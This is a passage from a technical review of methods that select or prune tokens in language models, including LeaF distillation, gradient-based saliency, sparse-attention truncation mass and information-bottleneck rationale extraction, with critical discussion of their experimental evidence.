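For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the improvement comes from code completion, where CDT scored 65.6 and ordinary training 57.1. Without that category, CDT's lead shrinks from 2.2 to 0.6 points. The code test measures how closely the output matches a reference text, so it penalizes answers of the wrong length. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o loses points for writing too much, while the CDT model writes a short, correct completion. Part of the code gain may therefore come from shorter answers.

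The significance tests compare CDT with each model before training, so they don't separate the effect of changing embeddings from that of extra training.

CDT made Llama-3.1-8B better at using distant information but slightly worse at predicting text in general. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 3.22 to 2.10 on tokens that depend on distant text. On all tokens, it rose from 4.79 to 5.19, compared with 4.86 after ordinary training.

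### LeaF

CDT's score can't distinguish misleading tokens from useful ones. In *Learning to Focus*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to tell them apart with a second model. Their method, LeaF, is a form of distillation. It trains a student model with 1 to 3 billion parameters to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher with 70 or 72 billion.

LeaF looks for distracting tokens in problems that the teacher solves and the student doesn't:

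1. Compute the absolute gradient of the loss with respect to each token for both models.
2. Rescale each model's gradients so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1.
3. Subtract the student's value from the teacher's, and rescale the differences in the same way.
4. Select tokens whose result is below a threshold, typically between 0.05 and 0.15. The student is sensitive to these tokens and the teacher much less so.
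5. Keep a token only if both models answer correctly after its removal.

The rescaling in step 3 always gives at least one token a value of exactly 0. Every prompt therefore has at least one candidate token, even if the student's and teacher's gradients are almost the same. Only the last step can reject every candidate.

The student then trains on the original prompt $X$ and on a version without the distracting tokens $A$:

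$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(y\mid X)\,\|\,p_S(y\mid X)\big)+(1-\lambda)D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(y\mid X\setminus A)\,\|\,p_S(y\mid X\setminus A)\big).$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. Unlike saliency-guided training, this loss doesn't directly compare the student's outputs with and without the distracting tokens, so the student can only learn to ignore them by imitating the teacher on both versions. A second form of LeaF also removes distracting tokens from earlier parts of the response.

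#### Gains from training

The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks and three code benchmarks.

| Student | Maths, ordinary distillation | Maths, LeaF | Code, ordinary distillation | Code, LeaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.0 | **34.7** | 17.4 | **19.8** |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.3 | **53.2** | 31.9 | **34.5** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 60.4 | **62.5** | 19.8 | **21.9** |

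The figures in the table are for the form of LeaF that prunes both prompts and responses. It gains an average of 2.3 points on maths, compared with 1.5 for pruning prompts alone. Guo and colleagues report average gains of 2.41 points on maths and 2.48 on code, but the maths figure matches picking the better form separately for each student and benchmark. The improvement is consistent across students, but individual benchmark results are less certain. For example, a score near 50% on the 500 problems of MATH-500 has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

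#### Pruning without training

Guo and colleagues also report that removing distracting tokens from the prompts, with no further training, raised the students' accuracy by over 20% on maths and over 10% on code. But they measured this only on problems that the student had got wrong before pruning. Accuracy on those problems starts at zero and can only rise, and the experiment leaves out problems where pruning would turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

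The selection rule inflates the gain further. LeaF's definition of a distracting token requires the student to answer correctly without it, so removing such tokens improves accuracy by construction. The appendix mentions only the gradient comparison for this experiment, so that requirement may not have applied. Even then, part of the gain could arise because any change to a prompt occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one.

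The more deletions a method tries, the more likely one is to correct a wrong answer by chance. Suppose that removing a random span corrects a wrong answer 5% of the time. If the method makes ten independent attempts, at least one will succeed about 40% of the time, and the method will label the span removed in that attempt distracting.

*Less Noise, More Voice* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, scored each prompt token by how much its probability differed between the model being trained and a reference model. Removing the highest-scoring 1% to 5% of tokens improved results for only about 20% of prompts. The paper's method, LENS, therefore uses a pruned prompt only when it raises the success rate, and trains the model to produce the successful answers when given the original prompt. LENS does not use gradient saliency, and it beat ordinary reinforcement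 learning by an average of 3.88 points on maths.

#### Random and perplexity-based pruning

To test whether the choice of tokens mattered, Guo and colleagues repeated the distillation with the same number of tokens masked at random. Random masking produced worse results than ordinary distillation on GSM8K and OlympiadBench and slightly better results on MATH. Masking the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict helped modestly on GSM8K and MATH, but did about as well as random masking on OlympiadBench. Gradient-based masking did best on all three benchmarks.

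This is good evidence that LeaF's benefit doesn't come from masking in general. But random masking apparently skipped the check that removing tokens led to a correct answer, so the comparison mixes the effect of gradients with the effect of the check. Perplexity-based masking is a closer control because it used the same filtering process as LeaF. It had no teacher, however, so LeaF's advantage over it could come from the teacher's knowledge. A fairer comparison would use the difference between the teacher's and the student's perplexity for each token.

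#### One span at a time

Guo and colleagues also compared two ways of removing the selected tokens. Collective pruning removes all of them at once, while span pruning removes one continuous stretch at a time and creates a separate training example for each. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

| Training method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 34.0 | 50.0 |
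| Collective pruning | 34.2 | 49.2 |
| Span pruning | **37.4** | **54.4** |

They suggest that removing every selected token breaks up sentences and makes the prompt incoherent. This is plausible, since maths problems often depend on small words such as "all" or "each". But span pruning can also create several training examples from one prompt, while collective pruning creates only one. An experiment to separate these explanations would need to use the same number of examples for both versions.

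### Whether better task scores mean accurate gradient scores

A gain in task performance shows that the whole training procedure was useful. The gradient scores may have helped by identifying the tokens the model used, but the procedure could also work because masking makes the model more robust, an outcome check removes bad choices, or the scores favour nouns and verbs over words such as "the".

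*SemMask* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used controls that rule out some of these alternatives. The researchers trained diffusion language models, which start with fully masked text and fill in many positions over several steps. During training, SemMask leaves high-gradient tokens visible more often and gives them more weight in the loss when they are hidden. The researchers compared different rules for choosing these tokens and used BLEU to score the models' stories against human-written ones.

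| Tokens given priority | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest gradients | 21.05 | 25.10 |
| Rare words | 35.32 | 39.15 |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives | 36.41 | 41.54 |
| Random | 36.67 | 39.40 |
| Highest gradients | **39.21** | **46.13** |

Reversing the gradient ranking did far more harm than choosing tokens at random, so the ranking contained information that mattered for training. The original ranking also beat a simple rule based on parts of speech, although the highest-gradient tokens were mostly nouns and verbs. These controls are stronger evidence that the gradients are useful than a comparison with ordinary training would be, but they show only that the scores help in choosing what to learn first, not that high-scoring tokens determined any particular prediction.

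Tokens that hardly affect performance can also have large gradients. In *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025), researchers added 50 mask tokens to the inputs of several diffusion models. The masks had much larger gradients than the real words in every model, including the Dream models, whose performance did not drop correspondingly.

Separating usefulness from accuracy would take a few further controls:

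| Control | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Mask random tokens and apply the same outcome check | Whether the gradients add anything to trial and error |
| Apply CDT's embedding change to random tokens | Whether CDT needs to identify irrelevant text |
| Replace some of the scores with random numbers | Whether task performance falls as the scores get worse |
| Recompute the scores after a tiny change to the embeddings | Whether the method keeps selecting the same tokens |
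| Plant tokens that are known to determine the answer | Whether the scores find the tokens the model uses |

Only the last one tests faithfulness directly. Tang and colleagues' artificial task comes close, because they know which facts support the answer. But a model that answers "office" may have guessed from the interfering sentence about Mike, so they would also need to check that changing Mary's movements changes the answer.

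## Measurements of the information lost by keeping fewer tokens

Removing tokens can take away information a model needs, as LeaF's results with one-span pruning suggested. Researchers have measured this loss in attention weights, outputs, task accuracy, and how well people can guess the model's prediction from the remaining words.

### Truncation mass

Suppose a model computes softmax attention weights $p_i$ and then keeps only a set $S$ of tokens. Fan and Tan (2026), in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention*, call the discarded share of the weight the truncation mass:

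$$\alpha=\sum_{i\notin S}p_i.$$

The model rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again. A kept token gets $q_i=p_i/(1-\alpha)$, and a discarded one gets $q_i=0$.

Fan and Tan compare the two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each set is from their average, $m=(p+q)/2$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

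For a kept token, $p_i=(1-\alpha)q_i$, so $m_i=(2-\alpha)q_i/2$. The ratio $p_i/m_i$ is then $2(1-\alpha)/(2-\alpha)$ and $q_i/m_i$ is $2/(2-\alpha)$, whichever kept token we choose. For a discarded token, $m_i$ is half of $p_i$, so $p_i/m_i=2$. The kept tokens hold a share $k=1-\alpha$ of the original weight and all of the new weight, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=\log 2+\tfrac12\big[k\log k-(1+k)\log(1+k)\big].$$

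In the earlier example with softmax weights of 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13, dropping the last token changes the other two weights to 0.62 and 0.38. Using the unrounded weights, $\alpha$ is 0.133 and the divergence is about 0.048 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The maximum possible divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats.

The divergence depends only on $\alpha$, so dropping ten tokens with 1% of the weight each gives the same divergence as dropping one token with 10%. Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* that $\alpha$ is also the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new weights. The two measures therefore express the same quantity on different scales. Fan and Tan found that the formula matched about 270,000 rows of GPT-2's attention weights almost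 perfectly, but this only checks the algebra and the code, since the formula holds for any softmax weights.

### Attention weight discarded in GPT-2

Fan and Tan measured $\alpha$ in the smallest GPT-2 model, averaging over all 144 attention heads and eight texts. The table shows the result of keeping 32 of 1,024 tokens.

| Tokens kept | Weight discarded | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Highest weights | 20% | 0.086 |
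| Local window | 63% | 0.345 |
| Random | 97% | 0.647 |

We can learn little about GPT-2 from the random result, because a random 3% of the tokens will hold about 3% of the weight in any model. The other two results show that the choice of tokens matters a lot. The divergences are slightly higher than the formula gives for the average $\alpha$ because the formula rises at an increasing rate, so the heads that lose most raise the average.

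The loss grew with text length. When Fan and Tan kept the $\sqrt L$ highest weights in a text of $L$ tokens, the share of weight discarded rose from 16.6% at 64 tokens to 20.2% at 1,024, while the share of tokens kept fell from 12.5% (8 tokens) to 3.1% (32 tokens). The local window kept 32 tokens at every length, and its divergence was already 0.291 at 64 tokens, when it covered half the text, and rose only to 0.345. Much of the weight it missed was probably on the first token, which often acts as an attention sink.

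#### A bound based on independent scores

To explain the growth, Fan and Tan assume that the relevance scores are independent draws from one distribution. Let $R$ be the ratio of kept weight to discarded weight, so that $\alpha=1/(1+R)$. If the model keeps $M$ of $L$ tokens, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R\le\frac{M}{L-M}\exp\!\Big(2\sqrt2\,\sigma\sqrt{\log(eL)}+\sqrt2\,\sigma+4\sigma\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)}\Big),$$

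where $\sigma$ limits how widely the scores vary. If $M$ grows no faster than $\sqrt L$, the fraction eventually shrinks faster than the exponential grows. The upper limit on $R$ then falls with length, and the guaranteed minimum loss rises.

With the typical constants that Fan and Tan take from BERT and a 95% confidence level, the guaranteed minimum loss from keeping 32 of 1,024 tokens is only 0.11% of the weight. The measured losses are roughly 200 to 900 times larger. Fan and Tan acknowledge that the bound is one to three orders of magnitude too loose. They attribute this to the independence assumption, which does not account for how strongly real attention concentrates on a few tokens.

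That can't be the whole explanation, because random selection would discard about 97% of the weight even if the scores were independent. The proof is crude because it treats every kept token as if it had the highest score and every discarded token as if it had the lowest.

*Beyond Sparse Weights* (Yang and Li, 2026) analyzes attention scores drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In a long text, keeping 90% of the attention weight would take about 61% of the tokens, even though only a few tokens would have conspicuously large weights. By the same formula, keeping 80% would take 44% of the tokens, whereas GPT-2 needed about 3%. Real attention can therefore be far more concentrated than the formula predicts, but a few bright spots on an attention map don't show that the remaining tokens hold little weight.

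#### Fewer connections and overfitting

Fan and Tan argue that discarding connections also has a benefit, because it leaves a model fewer ways to fit accidents in its training data. For $n$ training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, they bound the expected gap between training and test loss by

$$\sqrt{\frac{M}{2n}\left(\log\frac{eL}{M}+\log\Big(1+\frac2\epsilon\Big)\right)}.$$

The first logarithm comes from counting the possible sets of $M$ tokens, and the second from counting the possible weights at precision $\epsilon$. With 10,000 examples, 1,024 tokens and a precision of 0.01, the bound is 0.57 if the model keeps every token and 0.13 if it keeps 32.

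This bound applies to a much simpler model than a transformer, one that attends to the same positions with the same weights for every text. Reducing the upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. Fan and Tan also trained sparse models on random noise and found that the gap widened as $M$ increased. Extra connections therefore helped the models memorize noise, but the experiment doesn't show that sparse attention generalizes better on real text.

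### From attention weights to outputs

Truncation mass compares weights, not outputs, so a token with little weight can still matter. An attention head multiplies each weight by a value vector $v_i$, computed from the token's internal representation, and adds up the results. Tzachristas and colleagues prove that truncation changes this sum by exactly

$$\|o_{\text{full}}-o_{\text{kept}}\|=\alpha\,\|\bar v_{\text{dropped}}-\bar v_{\text{kept}}\|,$$

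where each $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the value vectors in that group.

With the earlier weights of 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13, dropping the last token gives a truncation mass of 0.13 whatever the tokens' values are, but the change in the output depends on those values. If each value is a single number and all three are 1, the output stays at 1. If the last value is −9 instead, the output changes from −0.3 to 1.

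There is some evidence that attention weights can understate a token's influence. *Focus Matters* (2026) examined the quarter of image tokens that received the least attention in vision-language models. These tokens influenced the output of the attention layers more than their small weights would suggest, though they didn't dominate it.

*Attention-Mass Condensation for Sparse Decoding* (Ruiz Williams, 2026) reports two tests of keeping 97 positions per head in Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. On one text of about 2,000 tokens, the kept positions held 89% to 95% of the attention weight in three of the model's layers. In a separate test of retrieving a fact from a long text, the model produced the correct first token in 27 of 45 cases with full attention, but in only 8 with 97 positions. The discarded positions held little weight on average, but they apparently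 included information needed to retrieve the fact.

Discarding tokens can also help. Yang and Li analyse a case in which one token carries the answer and thousands of others carry noise. Full attention can spread most of its weight over the noise, while keeping only the highest-scoring tokens removes much of that noise. But full attention does better when the task is to combine information from the whole text. Their simulations showed both effects, though in their tests on real retrieval and aggregation tasks, full and truncated attention were statistically indistinguishable.

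### Loss in predictions and tasks

Ruiz Williams also measured how much Qwen2-0.5B's predictions worsened as it kept fewer tokens. The model always kept the first token and the most recent 64, and it also kept blocks of 16 earlier tokens that seemed relevant on average. The table shows the median increase in perplexity over five texts at each length. Perplexity here measures how well the sparse model predicts text generated by the full model.

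| Positions kept | 2K tokens | 8K tokens | 16K tokens | Worst text at 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 12.5% | 13.3% | 40.8% | 9,877% |
| 193 | 2.6% | 4.5% | 25.7% | 2,688% |
| 385 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 498% |
| 769 | −0.3% | −0.1% | 4.6% | 152% |

The median information losses look small at the larger budgets, but the losses for some individual texts were large. When the sparse model wrote its own continuations, none of the 60 runs matched the full model's text for 128 tokens. Some of these continuations may have been just as good, since a single different word ends a match.

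These losses combine the effect of keeping few tokens with the effect of choosing them badly. Researchers can separate the two by computing full attention first and then keeping the tokens with the highest weights. This saves no computation, but it removes errors in finding those tokens. *Kascade* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B could then match its full accuracy on a question-answering benchmark with only 2.5% of the tokens. In the tests in *Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval* (2026), however, keeping exactly the highest-weighted tokens changed the most likely next token 12% to 13% of the time. A method that limited the estimated error instead of fixing the number of tokens changed it only about 1% of the time. A benchmark score can therefore stay the same even when many individual predictions change.

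#### How many tokens different tasks need

In *The Sparse Frontier*, Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six sparse-attention methods on three families of language models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on nine tasks. When the models used a twentieth of the usual attention connections, they lost about 33% of their average score on inputs of 16,000 tokens, 26% at 32,000 and 20% at 64,000.

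Nawrot and colleagues kept a fixed fraction of the connections, while Fan and Tan's fraction shrank as the length grew. This difference may explain why this result seems to contradict Fan and Tan's finding that loss grows with length. To hold the loss at about 20%, the models needed a tenth of the connections at 16,000 tokens (equivalent to about 1,600 tokens), a fifteenth at 32,000 (about 2,100) and a twentieth at 64,000 (about 3,200). The budget doubled when the length quadrupled, which fits the $\sqrt L$ growth that Fan and Tan recommend. But the budgets are about 12 or 13 times $\sqrt L$, and three approximate points can't establish a general rule.

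Results also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Models answered one question about one document with little loss of accuracy even when they kept only a twentieth of the connections. They did substantially worse with a tenth to a fifth of the connections when they had to answer 16 questions about different chapters of a story. On tasks that required scattered information or most of the text, such as finding the chapters in which nobody bought anything, some methods lost accuracy even with a third to a half of the connections.

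Nawrot and colleagues didn't retrain the models, and training can reduce the loss from keeping fewer tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 73.8 on seven image benchmarks with all its tokens. Chen and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded token savings, and it scored 73.6 with a quarter of the tokens. Two methods without such training scored 69.9 and 71.2 with about half the tokens.

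### The information bottleneck

Truncating attention removes only connections, so a token that one head drops can still affect the output through another. A stricter approach removes words from the input and makes the model predict from the remaining words, which are called a rationale.

The information bottleneck gives a formal account of what a rationale should contain. Let $X$ be the text, $Y$ the label and $Z$ the rationale. The goal is to minimize

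$$I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Z;Y).$$

Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one variable reveals about another. The rationale's score rises with the information it carries about the label and falls with all the information it carries about the text, and $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two. Truncation mass has no term for the label, so it counts the loss of a useless token the same as the loss of a decisive one with equal weight.

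Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, turn this into a training loss for two BERT models. The first gives each sentence $j$ a probability $\theta_j$ of staying in the rationale, and the second predicts the label from the sentences that stay:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[-\log q(y\mid Z)\big]+\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta_j\,\|\,\pi).$$

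The prior $\pi$ is the share of sentences that the user wants to keep. With $\pi=0.2$, the penalty is 0.22 for dropping a sentence with certainty and 1.61 for keeping it with certainty. Keeping it is better only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than 1.39, which means making the correct label more than four times as probable.

The user's choice of $\pi$ matters because the penalty doesn't measure length directly. If $\pi$ were close to 1, the penalty for keeping the whole text would be almost zero.

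#### Accuracy with shorter rationales

The table compares models given the full text with models given only the extracted sentences. The scores are F1, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Sentences kept | Full text | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 20% | 89.5 | 84.7 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 25% | 66.8 | 62.1 |
| Film reviews | 40% | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 20% | 65.6 | 65.2 |
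| Results of medical trials | 20% | 52.1 | 46.3 |

Paranjape and colleagues also report development-set results at several lengths for two of the tasks.

| Film-review sentences kept | F1 | FEVER sentences kept | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.0 | 100% | 90.5 |
| 98% | 91.0 | 96% | 88.5 |
| 45% | 87.0 | 20% | 85.6 |
| 40% | 86.5 | 14% | 85.6 |

On FEVER, keeping a fifth of the sentences lowered the score by about 5 points, and keeping only 14% lowered it no further. The film-review figures are less reliable because they show a 3-point gain from removing 2% of the sentences, and removing so few is unlikely to help that much.

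Shortening the text doesn't always lower accuracy. Models trained and tested only on sentences that people had marked as evidence scored 91.8 on FEVER, 76.6 on MultiRC and 97.0 on film reviews, all higher than with the full text. The people marking the sentences presumably knew the correct answers, so it is unfair to expect the same scores from a model that has to find the evidence itself. But when people marked the evidence in only a quarter of the training examples, the scores of models using extracted rationales rose to 88.8 on FEVER and 66.4 on MultiRC, almost as high as with the full text.

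In one error reported in the paper, a bad selection lost the critic's verdict. The critic praised the film *Babe* at length before panning its sequel, the film under review. The model selected the praise for *Babe* and classified the review as positive.

### Loss to the reader

A rationale that is sufficient for a model may not be sufficient for a person. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained models to extract 10% to 50% of the words in a film review. They showed the extracts to 110 people, who guessed whether each review was positive or negative. They used 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly, and nobody saw the same review twice.

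With 10% of the words, people's accuracy was 0.61, compared with 0.63 for random words. The table shows F1 scores for identifying negative reviews.

| Share of words shown | Model's extract | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | **0.62** |
| 20% | **0.67** | 0.64 |
| 30% | **0.75** | 0.66 |
| 40% | **0.80** | 0.70 |
| 50% | **0.78** | 0.70 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of longer extracts levels off at around 40%. That fits the scores for negative reviews, but the score for positive reviews still rose from 0.81 to 0.85 between 40% and 50%.

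At the longest setting, which kept half the words, the model scored 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model that read the full text. By that length, its extracts were clearly better than random words, but readers still misjudged many reviews that the model had classified correctly.

Short extracts can also mislead readers by leaving out context. Shen and colleagues give the example of a model that selects "life-affirming" from a review without the "not" before it. The model may still classify the review correctly from other patterns it has learned, but a reader would take the extract as praise.

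In Treviso and Martins' test, readers correctly guessed 89% of a classifier's predictions from five attention-selected words per film review. They did far better than Shen and colleagues' readers, who saw 10% of the text. The two experiments used different classifiers and reviews, but the gap suggests that a few obviously positive or negative words can help a reader more than a longer extract without them.
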